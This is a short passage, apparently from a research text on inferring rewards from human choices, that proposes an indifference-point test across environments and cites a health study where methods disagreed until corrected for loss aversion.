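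The first of these would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could find the task reward at which a person is indifferent between a given state and the reference state, then repeat the measurement in an environment with different dynamics. If the model is right, the two results should agree.

The closest evidence is the health study by Lipman and colleagues, in which two methods gave different values for the same state of health until the researchers corrected for effects such as loss aversion. A learner that assumes people choose optimally could likewise infer different rewards for the same person from different tasks. But the participants answered hypothetical questions about illness, so the size of the effect in driving or housework is unknown.
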